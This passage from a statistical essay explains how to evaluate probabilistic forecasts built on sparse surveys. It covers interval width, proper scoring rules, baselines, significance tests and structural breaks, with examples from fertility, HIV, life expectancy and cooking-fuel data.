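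Even if the model forecast the latent value perfectly, a survey error of 3.4 points would make the interval 13 points wide. One survey would therefore be enough only if the forecast of the latent value had a standard deviation of no more than about 1.2 points. The government would probably need several surveys or a larger policy effect. It can make this calculation before anyone fits a model, and doing so turns "not so wide that they are impractical" into a claim that a test can refute.

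### When wide intervals are honest

Susmann and Alkema defend wider intervals, writing that more uncertainty in projections "is not inherently negative if it accurately reflects true uncertainty". Countries in the middle of their fertility decline have no data yet on low fertility, so a model can give narrow forecasts for that stage only by assuming a particular curve. If the curve is wrong, the narrow intervals are wrong too. Their own results offer some support. In Africa, with the 2003 cutoff, the B-spline model's intervals were wider than those of BayesTFR (1.40 children against 1.20), but its median error was smaller (0.29 children against 0.36).

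The defence depends on the condition in the quotation, which the modeller has to check. Wide intervals are justified if they match errors that nobody could have avoided with the data available at the cutoff. They are wider than necessary if the errors are smaller than the intervals imply, or if the model ignores information that would have reduced the errors.

One check is to divide the withheld surveys into three groups by interval width. If the widths reflect the actual uncertainty, errors are larger where the intervals are wider, and coverage is near the nominal level in every group. If errors are similar in all three groups, the intervals are too wide for some countries and too narrow for others.

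If errors are normal and all intervals are equally wide, a 95% interval should be about 5.8 times as wide as the median absolute error. In Susmann and Alkema's contraceptive-use forecasts, the ratio for the main model was 6.9 with the 2010 cutoff and 6.4 with the 2015 cutoff, yet coverage was slightly below 95% both times. Most countries may therefore have had wider intervals than necessary, while a few had errors far larger than the model implied. Differences in interval width between countries would also explain some of the gap, and sorting the forecasts by width would help to separate the two explanations.

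Another check is whether a different forecast can achieve the same coverage with narrower intervals. If a baseline that carries the last survey forward does so, the model's intervals are wider than they need to be. If neither the baseline nor several different models can do better, the intervals are probably about as narrow as the existing data allow, although a new source of data, such as records from family-planning services, could still narrow them. The widths of the supply-share intervals are in line with the forecast errors, but without a baseline nobody can tell whether those errors were avoidable.

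Wide intervals can help decide where to run the next survey if they reflect the real uncertainty. Suppose a model forecasts gas use with a standard deviation of 10 points in one country and 2 points in another, and a new survey in either would have a standard error of 3.4 points. If all the errors are normal, a survey would reduce the standard deviation from 10 points to about 3.2 in the first country, but only from 2 to about 1.7 in the second. The first country should be surveyed first, unless its interval is wide only because the model is too cautious there.

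## Scores that judge the whole predictive distribution

Coverage, width and error can rank forecasts differently. When Li and Raftery forecast women's life expectancy for 2000–2015, their model with smoking had a mean absolute error of 0.72 years, compared with 0.88 for a Bayesian method that the UN uses. But their model's 80% intervals were 5% wider and contained 89% of the observed values, which is further from 80% than the 82% contained by the UN method's intervals.

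A scoring rule settles such cases, because its average over the withheld observations gives each model a single number.

### What makes a score proper

Write S(F, y) for the score of forecast F when the outcome is y, with lower scores better. If the outcome Y follows the distribution G, the rule is proper, meaning that it rewards honesty, when

E S(G, Y) ≤ E S(F, Y)

for every forecast F. It is *strictly proper* if every other forecast does worse.

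The Brier score for yes-or-no events is the easiest to check. Suppose a forecaster believes that a country's next survey will find most households cooking with gas with probability q, but states the probability p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right does not depend on p, and the second is zero only when p = q. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by reporting the distribution they believe.

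The absolute difference between p and the outcome is an improper score. If a forecaster believes the probability q is 0.7, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 1, so the forecaster does best by claiming certainty.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, the report version of a 2007 article, showed that improper scores can reward forecasts with almost no uncertainty. They took 16,015 forecasts of air pressure whose stated spread was too small, multiplied the spread by a factor, and looked for the factor that gave the best average score. The best factors were between 1.62 and 2.41 under four strictly proper scores, but 0.05 and 0.02 under two improper scores, one of which meteorologists had used to judge forecasts.

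Simply adding up width and misses fails too. Suppose a modeller charges 1 for a miss and 0.05 for each percentage point of width. For a normal forecast with standard deviation σ, the cheapest interval extends k standard deviations either side, where

φ(k) = 0.05σ

and φ is the normal density. With σ = 3 points, k is 1.4. With σ = 12, the right-hand side is 0.6, but φ is never above 0.4, so the cheapest interval is a single point. The forecaster would report no uncertainty exactly where there is most. Gneiting and Raftery discuss a similar paradox and recommend the interval score instead.

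### Three proper scores

The *interval score* for a central interval from l to u with nominal level 1 − α is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y misses the interval)

The distance is zero if the observation y falls inside the interval. At the 95% level, 2/α is 40, so missing by one point adds as much to the score as 40 points of extra width. At the 80% level, it adds as much as 10 points of extra width.

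The factor 2/α makes the score proper. Raising the upper end of the interval by a small amount δ adds δ to the width and reduces the penalty by (2/α)δ whenever the observation lies above the interval. On average, these changes cancel when the probability of an observation above the interval is α/2, as it should be for a central interval.

The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, uses the whole distribution. If F(x) is the forecast probability of a result at or below x, then

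CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx

For each threshold x, the integrand is the Brier score for the event that the result is at or below x. Honesty minimises each of these scores, so it also minimises the integral. An equivalent formula is

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance between the draws and the observation. The second gives credit for spread, without which the best forecast would be a single value. For a point forecast the second term is zero, and the CRPS equals the absolute error. It has the same units as the observations, and a modeller who has simulated survey results can compute it directly from them.

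The *logarithmic score* is

−log p(y)

where p(y) is the forecast density at the observed value. If one model gives the observed value twice the density that another does, its score is lower by log 2, or about 0.69. The rest of the distribution does not matter. For a Bayesian survey model, the modeller averages the density of the survey result over the plausible curves, then takes the logarithm.

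If a normal forecast states a standard deviation s and its errors are normal with mean zero and standard deviation e, the expected scores are

CRPS: √(2/π) × √(s² + e²) − s/√π

logarithmic score: log s + e²/(2s²) + 0.92

The first formula gives a rough comparison for women's life expectancy. If the errors were normal and every interval had the median width, the average CRPS would be about 0.51 years for the model with smoking and 0.62 for the UN's method. The model with smoking would score better because its smaller errors more than make up for its intervals being too wide.

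### Four forecasters of gas use

The earlier example had an uninformed forecaster, who gives every country the same forecast of gas use, and an informed one, who knows each country's usual level. Suppose that their errors are normal with standard deviations of 12 and 3 points, and that both state these standard deviations correctly. Two other forecasters use the same central forecasts but are overconfident. The informed one states a standard deviation of 1 point, and the uninformed one states 3.

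| Forecaster | Stated sd | Sd of errors | Coverage of 95% intervals | Interval score | CRPS | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, honest | 3 | 3 | 95% | 14.0 | 1.69 | 2.52 |
| Informed, overconfident | 1 | 3 | 49% | 41.0 | 1.96 | 5.42 |
| Uninformed, honest | 12 | 12 | 95% | 56.1 | 6.77 | 3.90 |
| Uninformed, overconfident | 3 | 12 | 38% | 205 | 8.18 | 10.02 |

The two honest forecasters have the same coverage, but the informed one's interval score is a quarter of the other's. The informed, honest forecaster and the uninformed, overconfident one both give intervals 11.8 points wide, but the overconfident one's misses raise its average score to 205.

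Suppose both informed forecasters predict 40% and the survey finds 44%. The honest interval, 34.1% to 45.9%, contains the result and scores 11.8. The overconfident interval ends at 42.0%, so it scores 3.9 for its width plus a penalty of about 82 for missing by 2 points. If the survey had found 41%, the overconfident forecaster would have had the better score, 3.9 against 11.8, so a single survey can easily favour the overconfident one.

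All three scores rank the informed, honest forecaster first, as they must, but they differ on second place. The interval score and the CRPS rank the informed but overconfident forecaster above the uninformed but honest one, and the logarithmic score reverses that order. More data would not resolve this. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) points out that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited observations, so the choice of score has to reflect what the forecasts are for.

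A simulation by Gneiting and Raftery shows that a score can also rate the narrowest of several well-calibrated intervals worse than a wider one. They made 100,000 forecasts of a series whose variability depends on its current level. All three forecasting methods had coverage within 0.1 percentage points of 95%.

| 95% interval | Mean width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|
| From the true distribution given the current level | 4.00 | 9.55 |
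| The same interval every time | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Built for the smallest average width at 95% coverage | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The third method shrinks its interval to a single point when the outcome is most uncertain. This gives it the smallest average width, but its misses are larger, so its interval score is worse than the true distribution's.

### Splitting a score into calibration and information

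An expected proper score can be written as

miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

*Uncertainty* is the score from always forecasting the overall distribution of outcomes, so it measures how hard the problem is. *Discrimination*, which meteorologists also call resolution, is how much the forecasts would improve on that score if they were perfectly recalibrated. *Miscalibration* is how much worse the actual forecasts score than the recalibrated ones.

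In the gas example, the uncertainty is the score of the uninformed, honest forecaster. Recalibrating an overconfident forecaster produces the honest forecaster with the same information. The parts of the score are therefore differences between rows of the table.

| Forecaster | CRPS: miscalibration | CRPS: discrimination | Logarithmic: miscalibration | Logarithmic: discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
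| Informed, honest | 0 | 5.08 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Informed, overconfident | 0.27 | 5.08 | 2.90 | 1.39 |
| Uninformed, honest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uninformed, overconfident | 1.41 | 0 | 6.11 | 0 |

The CRPS and the logarithmic score disagree about second place because they weigh overconfidence differently against information. Under the CRPS, the informed but overconfident forecaster gains 5.08 from information and loses only 0.27 through overconfidence. Under the logarithmic score, it loses 2.90 through overconfidence, about twice what it gains from information.

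With real data, the modeller has to estimate the recalibrated forecasts. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, do this for the CRPS in a way that keeps all three parts non-negative. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) covers yes-or-no events and includes a set of solar flare forecasts with an infinite logarithmic score, and so infinite miscalibration. This happens when a forecaster gives probability zero to something that then occurs.

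There are usually too few household surveys for a flexible recalibration, which would fit chance patterns and show some miscalibration even for a perfect model. A simpler check is to multiply every predicted spread by the same factor and find the factor that gives the best score, as Gneiting and Raftery did for air pressure forecasts. The improvement estimates how much the wrong amount of uncertainty worsens the model's score, though it is slightly too large because the same surveys are used to choose the factor and to measure the improvement.

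### Clinic records and contraceptive use

Cahill, Sonneveldt and colleagues (2021), in *Using family planning service statistics to inform model-based estimates*, used the interval score to test whether clinic records improve forecasts of modern contraceptive use. Records of supplies handed out or visits made are a biased measure of how many women use contraception, partly because they can miss private providers. The year-to-year changes in these records follow the surveys better, so the model uses only the changes. Cahill and colleagues removed the latest survey in each of 24 countries and predicted it with and without the clinic records.

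| Model | Coverage of 95% intervals | Interval score | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys only | 92% | 0.269 | 0.042 |
| Surveys and clinic records | 92% | 0.222 | 0.039 |

The models had the same coverage, but 24 surveys were too few to distinguish them that way. The interval score fell by 17%, from the equivalent of an interval 26.9 percentage points wide to one 22.2 points wide.

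Narrower intervals probably explain little of the 4.7-point gain. When Cahill and colleagues compared the two models' estimates for 2020, the clinic records narrowed the 95% intervals by 2.7 points at most, and by a point or less on average for each type of record. Most of the gain must then come from the surveys that fell outside their intervals. With 92% coverage of 24 surveys, each model had two of these. Each point by which a survey falls outside its interval adds 40/24, or about 1.7 points, to the average score, so the whole gain could come from two misses that were 2.8 points smaller in total.

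The clinic records may well help. The root mean square error and the average bias also fell slightly, and *Enhancing the use of family planning service statistics* reports an improvement with a newer version of the method. But Cahill and colleagues gave no standard error for the difference in scores, which is needed because the result may depend on two surveys.

### HIV prevalence in 470 survey results

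*The Estimation and Projection Package Age-Sex Model and the r-hybrid model* (Eaton, Brown and colleagues, 2019) gives standard errors. The software it describes estimates the course of HIV epidemics in Africa from household surveys and tests of pregnant women. The paper compares three ways of modelling how the rate of spread changes over time. The r-spline model uses a smooth curve and pulls the transmission rate towards a value that would keep prevalence steady. The new r-hybrid model uses a simple curve for the early epidemic and a random walk for recent years. The r-trend model is an older alternative.

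They left out one regional survey result at a time, refitted the model to everything else, and predicted the missing result. The table gives the average CRPS in percentage points and the sum of the log predictive densities. A higher sum is better.

| Model | CRPS | Gap to r-hybrid (standard error) | Sum of log densities | Gap to r-hybrid (standard error) | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
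| r-hybrid | 0.98 | – | 245.7 | – | 91.5% |
| r-spline | 1.05 | 0.07 (0.02) | 171.5 | 74.2 (19.8) | 87.2% |
| r-trend | 1.07 | 0.09 (0.03) | 162.3 | 83.4 (19.2) | 85.5% |

The r-hybrid model was better than r-spline on both scores by three to four standard errors, but the gain was modest. Its CRPS was 7% lower, and its total log score over 470 results was better by 74.2, which means it typically gave the observed value about 17% more density.

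The standard errors are probably too small if they treat the 470 results as independent, because the results came from only 77 national surveys, with about six regions each. If score differences within a survey had a correlation of 0.2, the standard error for the CRPS would be about 1.4 times as large, and the gap to r-spline would be about 2.5 standard errors.

The ranking also varied by region. In southern Africa, r-trend had the best CRPS, 1.47 against 1.54 for r-hybrid, but the standard error of the difference was 0.08. In middle Africa, r-trend led by 0.07, with a standard error of 0.07.

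Eaton and colleagues did not withhold surveys by date. When they left out an early survey, the models could still use later ones, so their comparison mainly tests how well the models fill gaps. They repeated it for the latest survey in each of 158 regions, and r-hybrid again came first on both scores. But the models still had all the tests of pregnant women, including any from the year of the missing survey or later, which a forecaster would not have had.

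The two scores ranked different models second in this smaller comparison. The r-spline model had the better CRPS, 1.06 against 1.08, and r-trend had the better sum of log densities, 54.0 against 40.3. The gaps are small and may be due to chance, but the rankings could also differ because the logarithmic score penalizes large misses more heavily.

### Baselines and skill

A score has little meaning until there is another score to compare it with. *Skill* expresses the comparison as a proportion:

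skill = 1 − (average score of the model) / (average score of the baseline)

The skill score is 0 if the model does no better than the baseline, and negative if it does worse. Adding clinic records gave a skill of 17% relative to the survey-only model. Skill scores suit the interval score and the CRPS, which cannot be negative. The logarithmic score can be, so the modeller should instead report the difference between the model's score and the baseline's.

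How much a method appears to improve on others depends largely on the choice of baseline. In the test on 2000–2015, Li and Raftery's method had a mean absolute error for men 53% lower than Lee–Carter, a standard mortality forecasting method, but only 24% lower than the UN's method. Lee–Carter was a weak baseline here, as its 80% intervals contained just 14% of the observed values.

Three baselines suit sparse surveys:

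- *Last value.* This is the latest survey carried forward, with the range of past changes around it.
- *Last trend.* The forecast extends the line through the country's last two surveys. It suits rapid change but magnifies survey error.
- *Regional average.* The forecast is the average of the latest surveys in neighbouring countries. It is often the only choice for a country with no survey before the cutoff. For other countries, adding the region's average change to the last value is probably better.

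Extending the line through the last two surveys magnifies survey error. If each survey has an error of 3.4 points and the two are three years apart, a forecast five years beyond the last survey has an error of 10.7 points from survey error alone, compared with 3.4 for carrying the last value forward. If the true share changes at a steady rate, extending the line does better only when that rate is above about 2 points a year.

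The baseline must be a distribution as well. If it is only a number, its CRPS is its absolute error. A model with the same central forecasts, normally distributed errors and a spread that matches those errors would then show a skill of 29% only because it includes a spread.

Survey error also limits the skill any model can reach. With an error of 3.4 points, even a perfect forecast of the latent value has an expected interval score of 15.9. If the baseline forecasts the latent value with a standard deviation of 4 points, it scores 24.5, so no model can have a skill above 35%. A skill of 20% would then be more than half the maximum.

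Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, because the baseline's score in the denominator also depends on the outcomes. For the Brier score, the advantage of reporting probabilities that differ from one's true beliefs shrinks as the number of forecasts grows. It is safer to choose between models by their average scores and to use skill scores only to describe the size of the difference.

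### Scale and the weight of each country

Measuring errors on a different scale can change how two models rank. Many survey models work with the logit of a share p, log(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. For example, *Bayesian Statistical Modeling in Action for Estimation and Forecasting* describes survey errors on that scale. Suppose surveys find that 3% of households cook with gas in one country and 50% in another, and two models give point forecasts.

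| Model | Forecasts for the two countries | Total error in points | Total error in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2% and 44% | 7 | 0.66 |
| Y | 1% and 48% | 4 | 1.20 |

Model Y is better in percentage points and model X is better in logits. Percentage points suit a ministry that wants to know how many households to supply, while logits suit someone who cares about proportional growth where a fuel is still rare. A survey that finds 0% has no finite logit, so the modeller has to adjust it before using the logit scale.

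The logarithmic score avoids this problem. Changing the scale multiplies both models' densities at the observed value by the same factor, so the difference between their scores stays the same.

The average CRPS also gives more weight to countries where outcomes are harder to predict, because a model's CRPS is usually larger there. In the HIV comparison, southern Africa, where the epidemics are largest, accounted for 11% of the results but 18% of the r-hybrid model's total CRPS. Western Africa accounted for 16% of the results and 6% of the total. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a scaled CRPS that corrects for this. Another option is to divide each country's score by a typical error for that country before the cutoff, although that figure would be rough with seven or eight surveys per country.

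Corani, Damato and colleagues (2026), in *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series*, compared such scaling factors on three datasets of sales and spare parts. The choice between two models did not depend on which of three factors they used, but they still advise checking at least two.

They also warn against judging models by how often each one wins. Suppose every country has one withheld survey, and a forecaster correctly states that its errors have a standard deviation of 3 points. A rival makes the same central forecasts but states a standard deviation 15% too small. The rival's 95% interval score is better in 91% of countries, because its intervals are narrower and usually still contain the survey. But its average score is worse, 14.8 against 14.0, because the penalties for its occasional misses outweigh the gain from narrower intervals.

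Corani and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation with 100,000 test sets of four observations. When they scored forecasts of the 99th percentile, a forecast with a spread 15% too small beat the true distribution in 91% of the sets. It still won more often with 28 observations per set, but not with 100. Under the CRPS, the true distribution won more often even with four observations. Most countries have one or two withheld surveys, so when the score depends on the tails, scoring better in most countries is weak evidence that a model is better.

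The modeller also has to decide whether to give each survey or each country equal weight when averaging the scores. Averaging within countries first suits an agency that publishes an estimate for every country, while weighting by population suits one that reports a world total.

### Testing a difference between two scores

The usual method starts from the difference between the two models' scores on the same observation. Some surveys are hard for every model to predict, and subtracting removes much of this shared difficulty. If d₁, …, dₙ are the differences and d̄ is their average, the statistic is

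d̄ / (standard error of d̄)

The Diebold–Mariano test compares two models by dividing the mean difference in their scores by its standard error, which allows for correlation between successive forecasts of one series. If the models are equally good, ratios above about 2 or below about −2 are unlikely.

With surveys from many countries, the more important correlation is within countries. A simple version of the test is to:

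1. score both models on every withheld survey;
2. subtract one score from the other;
3. average the differences within each country;
4. divide the mean of the country averages by their standard deviation over √C, where C is the number of countries.

This treats countries as independent, so it does not allow for shocks that several of them share.

Interval scores need many observations to give a precise average. For calibrated normal forecasts, the 95% interval score of a single survey has a standard deviation almost as large as its mean (13.5 and 14.0 in the gas example). The standard error of an average over 24 surveys is therefore about 20% of the mean, and the figure for the CRPS is 15%. Differences between two models usually vary less than the scores themselves, but the 17% gain from clinic records is not large compared with these standard errors.

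The scores are also very skewed. When the forecast was normal and exactly right, Corani and colleagues measured a skewness of 8.2 for the 95% interval score, 3.7 for the 80% interval score and 1.9 for the CRPS. With a couple of dozen countries, the ratio of d̄ to its standard error may be far from normally distributed, so a permutation test is safer. The test randomly swaps the two models' scores within each country, many times, and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one.

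With large datasets, by contrast, even tiny differences tend to be significant under the Diebold–Mariano test, according to Corani and colleagues. They suggest Bayesian tests that include a range of differences too small to matter. For surveys, a modeller could set that range before the test, for example at 2% of the baseline's score.

### Choosing among the scores

The logarithmic score is the most sensitive to faulty records. Suppose one model correctly puts its errors at 3 points and a rival puts them at 3.5. Over 240 surveys, the first model's total logarithmic score should be better by about 5. If a data entry error puts one survey 30 points from the forecast, that survey favours the rival by 13, which reverses the ranking. It would also favour the rival by 37 on the interval score and 0.3 on the CRPS, but the first model's expected advantages on those scores are about 145 and 2.6, so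 the ranking would normally stay the same.

Forecasters can also exploit the logarithmic score by placing very high, narrow peaks of density on values they know will recur, as Gneiting and Raftery describe. Coal use is exactly 0% in many surveys, so a model with a sharp enough peak at zero could get an almost unlimited reward for predicting that a country without coal will still have none.

The interval score depends on only two percentiles of the forecast. Two models with the same 95% interval get the same score, even if one has its median in the middle and the other has it near the edge. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026) contrasts this with the CRPS, which combines all percentiles. But the CRPS penalizes overconfidence only lightly. In the gas example, the informed, overconfident forecaster's 95% intervals contained only 49% of the surveys, but its CRPS was 16% worse than the honest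 forecaster's.

None of the three scores has an absolute standard. An interval score of 14 may be excellent for gas use in a fast-changing country and poor for coal use in a country that burns none. Gneiting and Raftery note that scores are directly comparable only when the models forecast exactly the same cases, so readers cannot directly compare scores from different published tests.

Recent work does not identify a single best score. *ScoringBench* (2026), a general-purpose benchmark, reports several proper scores. *An Interval-Score ROC Curve for Assessment, Calibration and Ensembling of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2026) points out that an overall score can hide where a forecast fails, for example in the tails rather than near the centre.

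For a model of cooking fuels, the CRPS in percentage points seems the best main score, because it is the least noisy with few surveys and the least sensitive to faulty records. The 95% interval score should accompany it, since the CRPS might not reveal overconfident intervals. The logarithmic score is a useful check if the modeller also lists the surveys that contribute most to it, which are either bad records or the model's worst failures. The modeller should choose the main score, the scale and the country weights before seeing any results, because with three scores, two scales and three sets of weights to choose from, they could make either of almost any two similar models look better.

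## When the years ahead differ from the years withheld

Every score from a held-out test measures the errors of forecasts made from a past cutoff, but the forecasts people use start from today. Anyone who relies on the score must therefore assume that today's forecasts will be wrong about as often, and by about as much, as the earlier ones were. Withholding more data cannot confirm this, because the errors of today's forecasts do not exist yet.

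### How the assumption fails

A policy change can make past data a poor guide to the years ahead. Keilman (2020), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Population Forecasts*, scored forecasts for France, the Netherlands and Norway against their 2010 populations. The Norwegian forecast did badly at some ages because it assumed too little immigration. The European Union had expanded in the meantime, and more people moved to Norway than past migration suggested.

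Sometimes a trend breaks after the withheld years. *Assessing the Accuracy of National Population Projections* (Thomas, Syse and colleagues, 2022) compared Norway's official projections for 1996–2018 with what happened. The fertility projections had few systematic errors up to 2009 but a clear pattern of errors afterwards, which a test ending in 2009 would not have revealed. Life expectancy for Russian men fell from 64.2 years in 1989 to 57.6 five years later, according to Aris (2026) in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. Forecasters in 1989 had seen no similar fall in the preceding peacetime decades.

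When many countries share a break, a large number of surveys offers little protection. Suppose a worldwide break has a 5% chance of occurring in any year. Five withheld years contain no break with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The 13 years from 2017 to 2030 contain at least one with probability 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%. The chance of no break in the withheld years and at least one in the forecast years is therefore about 38%. The 240 withheld surveys in the cooking-fuel test do not change this figure, because they all come from the same five years.

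### HIV and life expectancy

An epidemic breaks the assumption that the years ahead will resemble the withheld ones, first when deaths rise and again when treatment arrives. In Botswana, women's life expectancy fell sharply as HIV spread, but quickly returned to its old level after the country introduced antiretroviral therapy (ART), which keeps infected people alive.

The UN's life-expectancy model predicts each country's gain over the next five years from its current level, and has no term for HIV. Godwin and Raftery (2016), in *Bayesian Projection of Life Expectancy Accounting for the HIV/AIDS Epidemic*, added one:

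ℓ(t+1) − ℓ(t) = g(ℓ(t)) + β [U(t) − U(t−1)] + ε

Here ℓ(t) is women's life expectancy in five-year period t, g is the gain expected without an epidemic, and ε is a random error. U is HIV prevalence multiplied by the percentage of infected people who do not receive ART, so it roughly measures untreated infection. The coefficient β is the same for every country.

They tested the model with and without the new term, fitting it first to data up to 2005 and then to data up to 2010. The table gives the results for countries with generalised epidemics, where more than 1% of the general population has HIV.

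| Cutoff | Period forecast | Countries | HIV term | Mean absolute error (years) | Inside 80% interval | Inside 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 2005–2010 | 40 | No | 2.40 | 53% | 63% |
| 2005 | 2005–2010 | 40 | Yes | 2.22 | 68% | 83% |
| 2005 | 2010–2015 | 29 | No | 4.95 | 45% | 52% |
| 2005 | 2010–2015 | 29 | Yes | 2.39 | 76% | 93% |
| 2010 | 2010–2015 | 29 | No | 2.24 | 59% | 62% |
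| 2010 | 2010–2015 | 29 | Yes | 1.74 | 83% | 97% |

The HIV term reduced error and improved coverage in every test. With the 2005 cutoff, the number of countries outside their 95% intervals fell from 15 to 7 in the first period and from 14 to 2 in the second.

Pooling the results would have hidden the problem. Across all 189 countries in 2010–2015, the 80% intervals from the model without the HIV term and with the 2005 cutoff had 80% coverage, but coverage was 45% in the countries with large epidemics and about 86% in the others.

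The UN had no new data for 11 of the 40 epidemic countries, including South Africa. Its 2010–2015 "estimates" for those countries were its own earlier projections, so Godwin and Raftery rightly excluded them, leaving 29. A companion study, *Probabilistic Population Projections for Countries with Generalized HIV/AIDS Epidemics* (Sharrow, Godwin and colleagues, 2016), kept all 40. Its 80% and 95% intervals for female life expectancy contained 75% and 90% of the outcomes, but about a quarter of those outcomes were probably projections too.

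### Whether a forecaster could have known

The largest reduction in error in the table is the hardest to credit to the model. As the equation is written, the gain in life expectancy depends on the change in untreated infection one period earlier. A forecast for 2005–2010 needs only changes up to 2000–2005, which had already happened by the cutoff, and the HIV term reduced its error by about 8%. A forecast for 2010–2015 made from 2005 also needs the change in untreated infection during 2005–2010, after the cutoff, when many governments were expanding treatment. The HIV term reduced the error of that forecast by half.

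Godwin and Raftery say they fitted the model to data up to 2005, but they do not mention replacing the later HIV and treatment figures with projections made in 2005. If they used the later figures, the test shows how well the model predicts life expectancy when the spread of treatment is already known. A forecaster in 2005 could have known that the drugs worked, but would have had to guess how many people would get them.

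The 2010 cutoff gives a fairer estimate of the improvement, a 22% reduction in error, because the equation then needs no future values. But the estimates of past prevalence, treatment and life expectancy date from about 2015, and a forecaster in 2010 would have had older and probably worse ones.

The intervals may also have been partly fitted to the outcomes used to test them. Godwin and Raftery set the interval widths from the model's past errors, with a separate and generally wider curve for countries with epidemics. They calculated those errors over the whole period from 1950 to 2015 and do not mention repeating the calculation without the withheld years. In the forecast for 2005–2010, coverage at the 80% level rose from 53% to 68% although the error barely changed, so most of that gain must have come from wider intervals.

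One published result also looks like a misprint. Godwin and Raftery give a 95% interval of 61.3 to 63.7 years for South Africa in 2010–2015, forecast from 2005, and write that it contains the outcome. But the UN's figure of 59.1 and the national statistics office's figure of 60.7 both fall below it. The interval is also much narrower than the one forecast from 2010, which ran from 56.6 to 65.1.

The HIV term reflects a real mechanism, and the model without it was plainly wrong for these countries. But the decision to include treatment came after everyone had seen life expectancy recover, and refitting the model cannot remove the influence of that knowledge.

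### Forecasts published in advance

A forecast published before the outcome avoids these doubts, since nobody could have tuned it to later data or chosen a flattering cutoff. Godwin and Raftery's study checks one such forecast, the UN's 2012 revision's projection of female life expectancy for 2010–2015 in countries with HIV epidemics. Its mean absolute error against the 2015 estimates was 2.70 years. Godwin and Raftery's own model, fitted to the 2012 revision's data, had an error of 2.17 years, but its forecast was published after the 2015 estimates existed. Botswana, where life expectancy recovered by nearly 20 years, may account for much of the difference between the two errors.

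The UN has a good record of forecasting the world's total population. Its 1968 revision projected 4.46 billion people for 1980, and the later estimate is 4.44 billion, according to Our World in Data. Its forecasts were less accurate for single regions and at longer horizons. A world total is easy to forecast because errors in opposite directions cancel.

Recent fertility has mostly been below the UN's central projections. Aris reports an estimate by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick that 37 countries recently recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3%. Do the Math's *Whiff After Whiff* (2024), a blog post that plots successive UN projections against later data, shows the same pattern in individual countries. In the United Arab Emirates, fertility fell from 1.79 to 1.33 children per woman between 2010 and 2019, and the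 latest figure was below the level that UN projections made from 2010 to 2017 gave for 2040. The blog's examples include countries where fertility fell by a quarter in nine years, and almost any forecast would look too high in countries picked for a steep fall.

Both comparisons use central projections, so they show the direction of the errors but not how many countries fell outside the UN's intervals. The UN issued its first official probabilistic projections for all countries in 2015, so a full count would cover only about a decade.

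The UN's own revisions support this. In its latest projections, the UN expects 700 million fewer people in 2100 than it did a decade earlier, a 6% reduction (United Nations, 2024). Over that decade, the probability that world population will peak this century rose from 30% to 80%, according to Down To Earth's *World Population Day*.

A calibrated forecaster's probability can rise from 30% to 80%. When a calibrated probability starts at 30%, the event happens in 30% of cases. Among the cases where the probability later reaches 80%, the event happens 80% of the time. So at most 30/80, or 37.5%, of the cases can ever reach 80%. Since calibrated forecasts can rise this far that often, such a rise is only weak evidence that the first probability was wrong.

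The best evidence on intervals comes from *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (Ciganda, Morini and colleagues, 2026), which refitted BayesTFR, the UN's fertility model, to data up to 1995, 2000 and 2006 and forecast 15 years ahead from each. Actual fertility fell below the intervals more often than above them. In countries where fertility started between 1.5 and 2.1 children per woman, the share of outcomes inside the 80% intervals dropped to about 63% at long horizons.

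In Susmann and Alkema's test with the 2003 cutoff, by contrast, nearly all the observations outside the intervals were above them. The two tests probably reveal different faults, because Susmann and Alkema included only countries still in the long decline from high fertility, while Ciganda and colleagues also included countries that had finished it. For countries that have finished the decline, BayesTFR projects that fertility will move towards a long-run level, which it first estimated from 21 countries where fertility had recovered, 19 of them in Europe.

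By 2006, fertility had fallen below 1.5 children per woman in 55 countries and territories. In 40 of them it later rose by at least 0.2 from its lowest point, but in 32 of those 40 it has since dropped below 1.5 again. A modeller who withheld the years just before 2008 would have seen the recoveries but not the reversals, so the test would have wrongly supported the assumption that recoveries last.

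Ciganda and colleagues have also published forecasts that later data can test. Their neural network, trained on the fertility histories of 230 countries and territories, projects more populations below 1.5 children per woman in 2038 than the UN does. In the refits, it was about as accurate as BayesTFR and its intervals scored slightly better. These results don't clearly show which model is better, and the outcomes up to 2038 will be better evidence.

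Alho and Keilman (2026), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Probabilistic Population Forecasts*, scored a published probabilistic forecast for Norway over 2003–2023 and found that net migration was systematically less accurate than births or deaths. Beyond 20 years, the birth forecasts seemed to lose accuracy much faster than the death forecasts, which a test with a horizon of five or ten years would not have shown.

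A rough check of this kind is possible for cooking fuels. Stoner and colleagues projected in 2021 that, under business as usual, 31% of the world's people would still cook mainly with polluting fuels in 2030. The 2026 edition of *Tracking SDG7* puts the number at 2.0 billion in 2024, which is about 24% of a world population of 8.2 billion and already well below the share projected for 2030.

This alone does not show that the forecast failed. The WHO has changed the model since 2021, so the newer estimates may also have lowered the figures for past years, which would explain part of the gap. The forecast also assumed no new policies, so a lower outcome may mean that policies worked. A better check would compare each new survey with the 2021 model's prediction interval for it, separately for countries with and without a major new fuel programme.

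### Testing across a break

One response is to use several cutoffs, as in rolling-origin evaluation, and make sure at least one test period contains a break. The modeller should report each period separately, because an average over three calm periods and one with a break would not show how accurate the forecasts were in either kind.

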